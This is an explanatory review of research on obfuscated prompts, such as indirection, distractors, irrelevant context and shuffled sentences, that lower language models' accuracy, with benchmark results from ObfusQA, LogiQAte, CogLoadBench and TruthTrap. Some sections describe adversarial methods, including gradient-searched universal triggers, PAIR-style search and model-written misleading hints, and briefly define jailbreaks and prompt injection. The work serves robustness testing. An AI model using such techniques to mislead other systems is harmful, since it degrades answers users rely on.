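# Obfuscated prompts that lower language models' accuracy, and how to detect and handle them

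## What an obfuscated prompt is

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a plain question correctly and then get it wrong in a more roundabout form. "In which country was Emilio Estevez born?" is a plain question. When Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, put it to four models, all four gave the right answer, the United States. Another version began with a remark about his father's artistic career, went on "in what nation did Martin Sheen's eldest offspring first draw breath", and ended by noting that he shares a name with a saint. Estevez is Sheen's eldest child, so the right answer was still the United States. Three of the models gave it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Spain. (Sheen's own father came from Spain, which may explain the slip.)

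The longer version is an obfuscated prompt, which makes a question harder to understand through its wording or the text around it but keeps the correct answer the same. The plain version is the base question, and a change that keeps the correct answer the same is an answer-preserving change. The Estevez example combines two such changes, indirection and a distractor. Indirection replaces a name or a stated relation with a description that the reader has to interpret, such as "Martin Sheen's eldest offspring". A distractor is added material that doesn't affect the correct answer but may suggest a wrong one, such as the remark about the father's career.

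A distractor alone can make a model answer wrongly. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended single irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. In one problem, Kim pays $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn the money back. She must clear $2,500 a month, so DeepSeek V3 correctly answered that her monthly revenue is $4,000. With a sentence at the end advising people to always save at least 20% of their earnings, it answered $4,625. The model apparently treated the advice as a condition of the problem. If Kim saved a fifth of her monthly profit, she would need a profit of 2,500 / 0.8 = $3,125 to repay $2,500 a month, and adding the expenses gives $4,625.

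### Ambiguous, incomplete and harder questions

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, so it may have more than one correct answer. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered correctly with Tbilisi or Atlanta, and a model that picks the reading the tester did not have in mind has made no error. It can be hard to tell whether an altered problem is ambiguous. Somebody might argue that the savings advice is a condition on Kim's business, which would make $4,625 at least defensible. Another problem that Rajeev and colleagues altered has only one reasonable reading. It asks for the chance of getting at least ten heads in twelve flips of a fair coin, given that the first two are heads. The remaining ten flips must include at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 cases, or 7/128. DeepSeek V3 answered 7/32 after a sentence about how much cats sleep was added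 to the problem.

An underspecified question leaves out a detail, but it counts as obfuscated if the context supplies that detail and the question still has one answer. Suppose Yara receives 49 brownies and loses 32, and then "the first person mentioned" collects another 23. The last sentence doesn't name her, but the phrase can only mean Yara, so she has 40. If the number 32 were missing instead, the question would have no answer. It would then be sensible to ask for the number or to say that the question has no answer as written, which researchers call abstention.

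Separating obfuscation from plain difficulty takes more care, because a harder question also lowers accuracy. Cognitive load theory, from the psychology of learning, distinguishes intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, from extraneous load, the difficulty added by how the task is presented. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) applies this distinction to language models with a set of test problems called CogLoadBench. In a very easy problem, Amy has $3, gives away $2, and has $1 left. A problem in which Julia starts with 276 tarts, hands out four sets of eleven, gets 19 back and loses ten has a higher intrinsic load, because reaching the answer of 241 takes more steps, and clearer phrasing can't remove them. Putting Amy's sum in the middle of nine others about other people's money raises the extraneous load, but her subtraction and its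 answer stay the same.

Indirection can test a model's knowledge as well as its reading. To answer the question about Sheen's eldest child, a model must know who that child is, which the base question had supplied. A model that lacks this fact will fail however well it reads. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), which examined questions that people had written to defeat a question-answering system, includes one with a longer chain, from the "I Have a Dream" speech to the Lincoln Memorial to Abraham Lincoln. Such a question tests knowledge and the ability to connect facts at least as much as it tests reading. A tester can partly separate these by asking the linking question on its own ("Who is Martin Sheen's eldest child?") before drawing conclusions from a wrong answer to the full question.

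### How this differs from jailbreaks and prompt injection

The obfuscated prompts discussed here make harmless requests and leave the user's task unchanged, but they lead the model to a wrong answer. Security researchers usually use "obfuscation" in a different sense, when discussing attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get content that the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, and it often disguises the request. Prompt injection plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries out a different task from the one its user set. A model should refuse the plain version of a jailbreak, but it should answer the plain version of an obfuscated question and give the same answer to the obfuscated version.

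The literature does not always distinguish prompts that lower accuracy from jailbreaks. Rajeev and colleagues call a wrong answer to a mathematics problem "jailbroken", partly because they adapted their search method from PAIR, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Search methods carry over from one problem to the other, but defences do so less well. A guardrail, for example, is a component outside the answering model that inspects its input or output and may block, alter or redirect it. If it is built to detect dangerous requests, it will find none in a coin-flipping problem with a fact about cats at the end.

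Injection is more closely related, since an attacker can plant a distractor in a web page just as easily as a command, but the text works differently. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a system in which one model learns to write misleading hints for mathematics problems that another model has to solve. The hints contain no new instructions. They typically start with a valid or familiar step and then introduce a fallacy, such as treating a true statement about two equal areas as if it made the whole figure symmetric. They also lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the training. The hints count as distractors because they leave the problem and its answer unchanged, though they are much more targeted than a fact about cats.

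### Early work, 2017 to 2019

Much of the early research concerned reading comprehension, in which a program answers a question by picking out words from a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph said that John Elway had played quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system asked to name that quarterback correctly answered Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

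Jia and Liang built such sentences from the question. A program replaced its names, numbers and some other words with similar or opposite ones, so that the question was about something else, then combined it with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang attributed the drop to "overstability", meaning that the systems could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They also required that a person still judge the reference answer correct and that the altered item stay close to the original, and these two conditions remain a good standard.

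Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, altered the question instead of the passage. They calculated how much each word of a question contributed to a network's answer, and found that generic words often contributed more than the nouns. Attaching content-free phrases built from such words, like "in not a lot of words", lowered the accuracy of a system that answers questions about tables from an already weak 33.5% to 3.3%.

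Both of these methods required some manual work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) automated the search and looked for a single string of words that would work on any input. The program starts with a filler, such as "the" repeated several times. It uses the network's gradients to estimate how changing a word would shift the output, picks the replacement that most favours the wrong answer across a batch of examples, and repeats the step. One test was natural language inference, where the network judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some of the words the program found may break the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, since putting "nobody" in front of a sentence may well change whether it follows. "Championship" is less likely to change the answer, but placing it in front of the second sentence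 cut one network's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.8% on pairs where the second sentence did follow.

The triggers also transferred between networks. A string built against one reading-comprehension network produced the attacker's chosen answer to 31.6% of "why" questions on that network and 49.7% on a different one that was not used in the search.

These were small networks trained for one task each, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the weakness has lasted. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that left the verified answer unchanged. Average accuracy was 58.7% without the passage and 12.3 percentage points lower with it. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the passage and one gained 0.2 points. The study covered one subject and one kind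 of distractor, so the loss may be larger or smaller in law or medicine. The answers looked no different with the passage, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on them. When Akimitsu requested an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 86% of responses without the passage and 85% with it.

### Who writes such prompts, and how to test for each case

Testers write obfuscated prompts on purpose. Outside the laboratory, most probably come from ordinary users who write them unintentionally, by pasting in a whole email thread or putting their question halfway through a complaint. Gupta and colleagues observe that real prompts are often long, messy or poorly organised. Some obfuscated prompts come from attackers, who gain from an error. Wallace and colleagues mention spammers who want to get past a filter, a fake news story with an extra sentence that makes a classifier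 accept it, and a web page altered so that a home assistant gives a vulgar answer. Another possible motive is to run up a bill, since the triggers that Rajeev and colleagues found sometimes made a model's response much longer even when the answer stayed right.

Accidental and deliberate obfuscation need different tests because a user sends whatever wording comes to mind, while an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that lowers accuracy most. An attacker may therefore easily find errors that are rare on average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each. If errors fell evenly across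 the questions, a model that scored 97% on a single try would answer all sixteen correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, where an attacker could find them again. The variants do not always share an answer, and more than half the questions involve images, so the result is evidence about reliability in general and provides little evidence about obfuscation.

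A test for attacks has to state what the attacker can see and how many attempts are allowed, because both can greatly change the result. In Jia and Liang's experiments, the four systems they studied most closely had an average F1 score of about 76% on unaltered paragraphs. Adding one approved sentence, chosen at random without access to the system, lowered the score to about 43%. When the attacker could query the system with up to five approved sentences and keep the most harmful, the score fell to 31%. A search over ten-word strings lowered it to 7%, but the search needed the system's answer probabilities and sometimes thousands of queries, and nobody checked that the strings left the correct answer unchanged.

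However, keeping the worst of several attempts lowers scores partly by chance. People answering the same altered questions lost 3.4 points with the random sentence and 13.1 when Jia and Liang counted the worst of up to five attempts. Much of that gap arose because each extra attempt was another chance for an unrelated mistake. A fair test of an attack therefore gives the base question as many attempts as the altered one.

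Accidental obfuscation is best tested on a sample of what users actually write, or something close to it, and measured first by the average drop in accuracy. This drop is usually smaller than the drop under attack. Mudrakarta and colleagues tried ordinary openings such as "tell me" and "answer this" on a system that answers questions about images. Three of these openings together lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 46.9%, while three phrases built from the words the network relied on most lowered it to 19%.

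An average can also understate the effect, because some questions go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. Researchers call either change a prediction flip when only irrelevant features of the prompt have changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) therefore also reports the typical size of the change per question in either direction and the mean loss on the worst-affected share of questions. Chance variation inflates both figures, so the method resamples answers from a common pool to estimate how large they would be if the irrelevant text had no effect.

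## Rewording a question without changing its answer

The question about Martin Sheen's eldest offspring comes from ObfusQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that Ghosh and colleagues released in August 2025. It has 256 base questions and three obfuscated versions of each, for a total of 1,024 items. Some of the same researchers later built LogiQAte, which obfuscates logic puzzles. A tester can copy both methods, but small choices in how they are applied strongly affect how much accuracy drops and what the drop means.

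### Factual questions

Most of ObfusQA's base questions come from TriviaQA, an older trivia collection. Ghosh and colleagues gave each base question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with three sets of instructions, one for each kind of obfuscation.

For named-entity indirection, Gemini replaces the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with synonyms, pronouns, descriptions or family relations, then rephrases the question to make it harder. "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a question about the person who "gifted us with the ability to converse audibly across long distance". The reader has to recognise that this describes the telephone before recalling Alexander Graham Bell.

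Distractor indirection makes the same kind of replacement but also adds a little context and some plausible wrong answers. In the telephone question, the achievement is now dated to 1876 and set "amidst competitors like Thomas Edison, Nikola Tesla" and other pioneers. The date is a useful clue, but a reader who hasn't worked out which invention the question means could be tempted to answer with either name.

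Contextual overload hides the question among extra details. Its instructions are to add irrelevant facts, plausible but incorrect ones, and a setting in time or place. The telephone version keeps the description and the date, but adds a convergence of electrical innovations, a mention of Edison, and a suggestion that the invention "may have occurred in Europe". That suggestion is misleading because Bell worked in North America, but the answer is still Bell.

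The base questions average 11.6 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Named-entity indirection raises the average to 41.9, distractor indirection to 62.3 and contextual overload to 116.1. Seven undergraduates checked and corrected Gemini's versions, but some may no longer have the same answer as the original question.

Gemini wrote each of the three versions separately from the base question, so they are not steps that each add one difficulty, although the telephone example makes them look that way. For "What is the capital of Australia?", one version identifies the country as the host of the 2000 Olympic Games, another calls it "the land Down Under", and the overloaded one names the Australian Capital Territory. A lower score on the version with distractors may therefore have causes other than the distractors. A tester who wants to measure their effect should write one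 indirect version and then add the distractors to that exact text.

The instructions for named-entity indirection also require Gemini to write questions that need "more reasoning or external knowledge", so many items, like the one about Sheen's eldest child, test knowledge as well as reading.

Ghosh and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, a rule that ignores case, punctuation and spacing but otherwise accepts only an answer identical to a reference answer. "Pope, and his relative" fails if the reference is "Pope". With no examples in the prompt, the percentages of correct answers were:

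| Model | Base question | Named-entity indirection | Distractor indirection | Contextual overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.97 | 46.48 | 25.78 | 30.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.91 | 36.72 | 26.17 | 35.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.69 | 43.14 | 29.80 | 32.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.27 | 44.92 | 32.03 | 36.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.81 | 31.64 | 23.05 | 23.44 |
| DeepSeek R1 (100 samples) | 71.25 | 42.30 | 28.45 | 33.90 |
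| o3-mini (100 samples) | 69.80 | 40.85 | 27.60 | 32.40 |

GPT-4o answered 174 of the 256 base questions correctly, but only 66 of the versions with distractors. Those versions were the hardest for every model in the table, although they are about half as long as the overloaded ones, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Gemini also did badly on the disguised questions, even though it had written them itself.

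DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored much like the other models, but this is weak evidence on whether reasoning helps. For budget reasons, Ghosh and colleagues tested them on only 100 samples, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly nine or ten percentage points either way. Exact match on 100 questions also gives whole percentages, so the reported 71.25% must come from repeated runs or some other count.

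Gentler rewording lowers accuracy much less than named-entity indirection, which took about 30 points off the average of the five models that answered the full set. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, so that they described their key subjects instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell 7 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Their breakdown by subject implies a fall of 11.5 points, though the two figures should agree. Ordinary paraphrasing, with no indirection, lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

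The multiple-choice format probably accounts for part of the difference from ObfusQA, because a model can recognise the right option without decoding every description. Individual models also varied widely around the average. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have helped it, although Gemini got no such benefit in ObfusQA.

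### Logic puzzles

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, introduces LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 logic questions. The questions are divided into four tasks, each with its own kind of rewording. The main advantage of LogiQAte is that a logic puzzle supplies nearly everything needed to solve it, so not knowing an obscure fact can't explain a wrong answer.

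The direction puzzles (252 questions) ask where somebody ends up after a walk. The rewording adds detours that cancel out. In the plain version of one puzzle, a person walks 5 km north and 3 km east. In the longer version the person walks 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. If each pair of numbers gives the kilometres east and north, the longer walk is

(0, 6) + (4, 0) + (0, −6) + (3, 0) + (−4, 0) + (0, 5) = (3, 5).

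The 6 km north cancels the 6 km south, and the 4 km east cancels the 4 km west. Both walks end 3 km east and 5 km north of the start, so the straight-line distance is √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.83 km. Other steps can come between the two halves of a detour, because the order of the steps doesn't change the endpoint.

Adding detours that cancel out only works for moves in fixed compass directions. "Turn left" depends on which way the walker is facing, so an added turn rotates the rest of the route unless a later turn undoes it. The question also has to be about the end point, because detours change the answer to "How far did she walk?" and may change the answer to "When do the two walkers first meet?"

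For the family puzzles (300 questions), GPT-4o replaced one relationship word with a longer description from a fixed list. At level 1, "father" can become "grandfather's only son", and at level 2 it becomes "great-grandfather's only grandson". If D is the wife of C and C is the father of F, then D is F's mother, and she is still F's mother when the puzzle describes C as F's grandfather's only son. The new wording adds information, since it rules out any brothers of C. This is harmless here, but it could cause problems in a puzzle that also mentions an uncle.

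The logic task has 272 true-or-false questions, each asking whether a conclusion follows from some premises. GPT-4o rewrote each premise using at least four standard equivalences, often nested, and left the names and the conclusion unchanged. For example, "If it rains, the ground gets wet" can become "If the ground does not get wet, it does not rain" (contraposition) or "It is not the case that it rains and the ground does not get wet". All three sentences are equivalent because each rules out only the case where it rains and the ground does not get wet. Combining several such changes soon produces sentences that look deliberately convoluted.

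In the number task (284 questions), the model has to find the missing term in a series in which some digits or numbers are encoded. One code replaces digits with names from the solar system, from the Sun for 0 to Pluto for 9, so 516 becomes "Jupiter Mercury Saturn". Another adds up the character codes of the letters in each name, so 4, which is Mars, becomes 77 + 97 + 114 + 115 = 403. The third uses MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a random-looking string of 32 characters. GPT-5 solved a series that read 2048, 516, 1032, 262, ?, 135, 270 once decoded. The series alternates between two steps. The first divides by four and adds four, and the second doubles the result, so the missing term is 262 × 2 = 524. Decoding is an extra task, which makes this rewording the least like what an ordinary user would type of the four.

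Borah and colleagues also scored answers by exact match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no examples, first for the plain puzzles and then for the reworded ones. The family puzzles have a third figure, for level 2.

| Model | Logic | Family | Number series | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 → 56 | 52 → 46 → 45 | 77 → 60 | 64 → 44 |
| o4-mini | 92 → 68 | 69 → 59 → 41 | 60 → 57 | 62 → 45 |
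| QwQ-32B | 77 → 61 | 42 → 26 → 19 | 55 → 53 | 59 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 68 | 51 → 35 → 19 | 15 → 2 | 52 → 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 → 69 | 49 → 26 → 21 | 28 → 6 | 29 → 17 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 74 | 57 → 37 → 27 | 24 → 4 | 29 → 14 |

All six models did worse on every reworded task. Two people who tried the puzzles averaged up to 99% on both the plain and the reworded versions, so at least these two careful readers could still solve the puzzles after rewording.

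The headline results are average drops of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. These are relative drops, meaning the share of its plain score that each model lost, not percentage points. On the number series, GPT-4o went from 24% to 4%, a loss of 20 points but a relative drop of 83%. GPT-5 lost 42 points on the logic task, but its relative drop was only 43%. With the four tasks weighted equally, the average loss was about 18 points for GPT-4o, 21 for GPT-5 and 16 for o4-mini, so GPT-5 lost more correct answers than GPT-4o despite its much smaller headline figure. Percentage points are the better measure for someone running a service because they give the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

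On the logic task, GPT-5 had the best score of the six models on the plain premises and the worst on the reworded ones. Its 56% on the reworded premises is not far above the 50% that guessing would get if true and false were equally common. GPT-5 may have lost track of the nested negations. Some rewordings may also have accidentally changed the meaning, which would lower the score of a model that reads very literally.

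A separate experiment suggests that the weakness is real but probably smaller. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied three equivalence rules to the formal version of each problem and turned the result back into English. The accuracy of the models tested (o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B) fell by up to 20 points when the researchers mixed the rules within a problem. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the models' answers changed, about 20 points more than when the same model answered the original problem again. The experiment used different models from LogiQAte and lighter rewriting, so the two don't give a single estimate of the loss of accuracy.

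Some models also stay accurate when symbols are renamed. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, renamed the terms in a set of whole-number exercises written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 kept theirs but took longer. However, GPT-5 lost 17 points on LogiQAte's coded number series. This may be because a model can write a proof using unfamiliar names, but has to turn "Jupiter Mercury Saturn" back into 516 before it can do any arithmetic.

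Two sets of identical scores in LogiQAte's tables are reason for some caution. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini have the same number-series scores in all six combinations of wording and prompt, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. If so, GPT-4o's 47% may be wrong too, since the largest of its four relative drops is on the number series. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also have the same logic scores before and after rewording, under every kind of prompt.

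Neither benchmark appears to have any published results for models released in 2026. ObfusQA's results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest of the six models in the LogiQAte table, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Results for current systems will probably differ, so testers will have to run the benchmarks themselves.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

Both benchmarks also tested whether a better prompt would help. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

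In ObfusQA, examples and chain-of-thought prompting brought small gains. For the five models that answered the full set, average accuracy on the obfuscated questions was about 33% with no help, 36% with examples and 39% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The 2.8-point gain from chain-of-thought over examples came mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved by 12.9 points on named-entity indirection and 10.6 on distractor indirection. The other four models gained only one point on average, and Gemini got 3.1 points worse on the questions with distractors.

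A prompt that raises accuracy can also increase the loss from obfuscation. The chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68% to 84% on base questions but only from 26% to 32% on questions with distractors, so the loss grew from 42 points to 52.

It isn't clear how much step-by-step reasoning this prompt produced. The prompt contains a warning that the question is obfuscated and instructions to strip away red herrings, recover the original meaning and then answer, but it ends with a request for the final answer "without showing any internal reasoning". GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so it may have written out no steps. The warning alone could account for some of the gain. A cleaner comparison would use one prompt with only the warning and another that lets the model write out its work.

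On LogiQAte, GPT-5's average relative drop in accuracy shrank from 27.0% without help to 20.2% with examples and 18.7% with chain-of-thought, but much of this reduction came from lower scores on the plain puzzles. On the logic task, chain-of-thought raised GPT-5's reworded score from 56% to 61% but lowered its plain score from 98% to 82%. Although chain-of-thought gave the smallest relative drop, examples gave the highest average accuracy on reworded puzzles across the four tasks, at about 59%, compared with 57% for chain-of-thought and 51% without help.

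Some of the benefit from examples may be unrelated to obfuscation. Examples raised GPT-5's score on the plain family puzzles from 52% to 73%, perhaps because they showed the answer format needed for an exact match. The other models followed no common pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's relative drop was smallest with examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was smallest with chain-of-thought, and o4-mini's stayed between 21% and 23% throughout.

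More specific instructions did little better. Liu and colleagues added the equivalence rules to the prompt, with explanations and formulas. On the mixed rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

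## Adding, scrambling and leaving out material

Surrounding a question with other material, reordering the facts or leaving one of them to be inferred can make a model answer wrongly, even if the question's wording stays the same. Gupta and colleagues designed CogLoadBench to compare these changes under the same conditions. Each prompt contains a target problem, usually mixed in with other problems of the same type, and ends by repeating the target question, which is the only one the model has to answer.

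### Five changes to the same problem

There are three types of problem. The maths problems are short sums like the one about Julia's tarts. The contextual-reasoning problems are chains of invented names, in which Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna and so on for five steps, and the model has to identify the first name. The analogy problems pair words with codes, such as "nevada: ho" and "las vegas: !ho", and the model has to work out the rule (here, putting an exclamation mark in front) and apply it to a new pair. The prompt lists three possible rules, so picking one at random would be right about a third of the time.

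Gupta and colleagues varied five factors. Distractor quantity is the number of other problems in the prompt, up to 49. Distractor similarity is how closely those problems resemble the target. For a target about Julia's scones, a dissimilar distractor might be about Gavin's catches and a similar one about Julia's cookies. A secondary task requires the model to remember three words, count how often "the" appears, or multiply 34 by 26 while it solves the target problem. Broken order shuffles the sentences within each problem or across all of them, but each sentence keeps a number showing where it belongs. Underspecification replaces a name with a phrase such as "the first person mentioned" or "the latter".

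Each factor has 200 base problems per family. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every version: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows their average percentage of correct answers before and after each change. After the first two rows, each maths or contextual prompt contains ten problems and each analogy prompt five.

| Change | Maths | Contextual reasoning | Analogy |
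|---|---|---|---|
| 9 other problems added | 89.3 → 87.8 | 93.3 → 93.8 | 75.5 → 41.9 |
| 49 other problems added | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | not tested |
| Similar instead of dissimilar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Counting "the" at the same time | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Sentences shuffled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
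| Sentences shuffled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| A detail left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Nine extra problems barely changed accuracy in maths and contextual reasoning, but 49 lowered it by about 14 or 15 points. The drop depended heavily on the model. In maths, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 44% with 49 extra problems, while Qwen3-14B's fell only from 92.5% to 91%.

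Similar distractors lowered accuracy by 8 points in maths, perhaps because details such as Julia's cookies and Julia's scones are easy to mix up. They did not lower accuracy in contextual reasoning, where each chain has its own names, so the question identifies the right chain.

The analogy results are hard to interpret. In these prompts, a similar distractor uses the same kind of word pair as the target but follows a different rule, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the numbering when inferring the rule. It isn't clear how anyone could then tell which rule the new pair should follow. The models scored 21%, well below the third that random picking would give. One would expect a score below chance if they followed the rule that most of the examples supported. Some of these prompts may be ambiguous, so the other two families are better evidence.

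The secondary tasks lowered accuracy less. In maths, counting lowered it by 6.1 points and multiplying by 3.2. Remembering three words did not lower average accuracy, but only because Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5 points. The other four models lost between 1 and 6 points.

Shuffling sentences lowered accuracy much more than adding problems did. Even Qwen3-14B, which had handled 49 extra problems well, fell from 98% to 65% in maths when the sentences of ten problems were mixed together. Shuffling doesn't change the correct answer, since Julia's gains and losses add up to the same total in any order. However, some of the drop in accuracy may come from a reasonable misreading. If "Julia owns 276 tarts" comes last, it sounds like the final count, and only the number attached to the sentence shows that it describes the start. The contextual chains avoid this problem because every sentence includes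 both the old item and the new one. Accuracy on them fell by 14 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of disorder alone.

Apart from losses due to the analogy family's own difficulties, the largest loss came from leaving out a name in the contextual chains. "Rodipu is converted into Tisape" became "The latter is converted into Tisape", directly after a sentence ending in "Rodipu". People often use such phrases, yet average accuracy fell by 36.9 points, and the best model still lost 23.5. One possible reason is that models follow the chain by matching names, and here there is no name to match. Accuracy on maths problems fell by only 7.9 points, and ambiguity may again explain some of that loss. In a prompt with ten problems, "the first person mentioned" could refer to someone in a different problem.

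The models could write only a brief explanation before answering, so these numbers may not apply to models that can reason at length, which might put the sentences back in order first. Gupta and colleagues also did not test people on the same prompts, so it is unknown how much accuracy a careful reader would lose.

### Contracts and scientific papers

Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger models have the same trouble with real documents by adding material from other documents to questions about commercial contracts and research papers. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and scored the answers by F1, the measure of word overlap that Jia and Liang used.

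With only the relevant contract extract in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 68.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.0. Adding 49 random extracts from other contracts lowered the scores to 40.8 and 53.6. These losses are larger than the small models' losses from 49 extra maths problems, even though the extracts are only paragraphs and the whole prompt is short by current standards. On the research papers, adding six unrelated papers lowered GPT-5's score from 50.6 to 37.9 and Qwen3-32B's from 45.1 to 14.1.

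Part of the loss on contracts may be an artefact of how the random extracts were chosen. Many contracts share the same kinds of clause, so a random extract from another contract could contain a rival answer to the question. Gupta and colleagues describe removing extracts with the same kind of clause from the similar distractors, but not from the random ones. Rival answers can't fully explain the loss, though, because the similar extracts lowered scores even more. With 49 of them, GPT-5 scored 29.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.5.

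Extra questions about the other documents also lowered the score on the target question. With five contract extracts in the prompt, GPT-5 lost 5.1 points and Qwen3-14B lost 17.8. With five papers, GPT-5 lost 13.3. Asking about several documents in one prompt is therefore likely to make each answer worse.

### Irrelevant rules in a logical argument

A model could confuse the contract extracts with the target in many ways because they are full of meaning. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested added material with much less meaning. They gave 16 open models a chain of four rules ("if A then B", "if B then C" and so on, with random strings in place of the letters), stated that the first item is true, and asked whether the last one is. They then mixed in 1 to 128 rules about unrelated strings.

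Irrelevant rules barely affected most models' accuracy. With 32 irrelevant rules, 15 of the 16 models still answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 90%. Nine models stayed at 95% or above with up to 128 irrelevant rules. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, falling to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Each of these figures comes from only 20 questions, so the 65% represents 13 correct answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%.

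A more serious weakness of the test is that the correct answer to every question in this part was "True", so a model that tends to answer "True" would look robust. Some of the models may do this. In another part of the study, Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All five smaller models without special training in reasoning scored zero, usually because they answered "True". The steady scores are therefore weak evidence that irrelevant rules are harmless, but the drops are harder to dismiss.

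### True facts that point to the wrong answer

A distractor can be true and on topic. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, with a hint that is true but doesn't answer the question. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The answer is Switzerland, since he married a Swiss student in 1914. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, and Germany is one of the four options.

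Averaged over nine models, accuracy fell from about 48% without the hint to 23% in English and 25% in Farsi. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from about 22% to 67% and 66%. GPT-4o resisted best, going from 57% to 44% in English, while DeepSeek V3 went from 53% to 17%. (GPT-4o's two scores for English with the hint are identical to its two scores for Farsi without it, so one pair is probably a copying mistake. The Farsi pair looks like the wrong one, since it would mean that GPT-4o chose the hinted option 42% of the time before seeing any hint.)

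The models' lack of knowledge probably explains much of this large drop. Without the hint, they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and a guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, so many of their answers must have been guesses. The prompt introduced the hint with "Here is a piece of information" and told the models to reply with only an option number, without any reasoning. A person who had never heard of Jamalzadeh's first marriage might well choose Germany too. When Shafiei and colleagues supplied a sentence that did answer the question, accuracy rose to about 97%, so the models clearly relied on whatever they were given.

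It would be more worrying if a hint overturned something a model knew than if it overturned a lucky guess. Testers can check this by using only questions that the model answers correctly several times in a row without the hint. Accuracy in TruthTrap halved, so some answers must have gone from right to wrong, but the averages don't show whether those right answers came from knowledge or luck.

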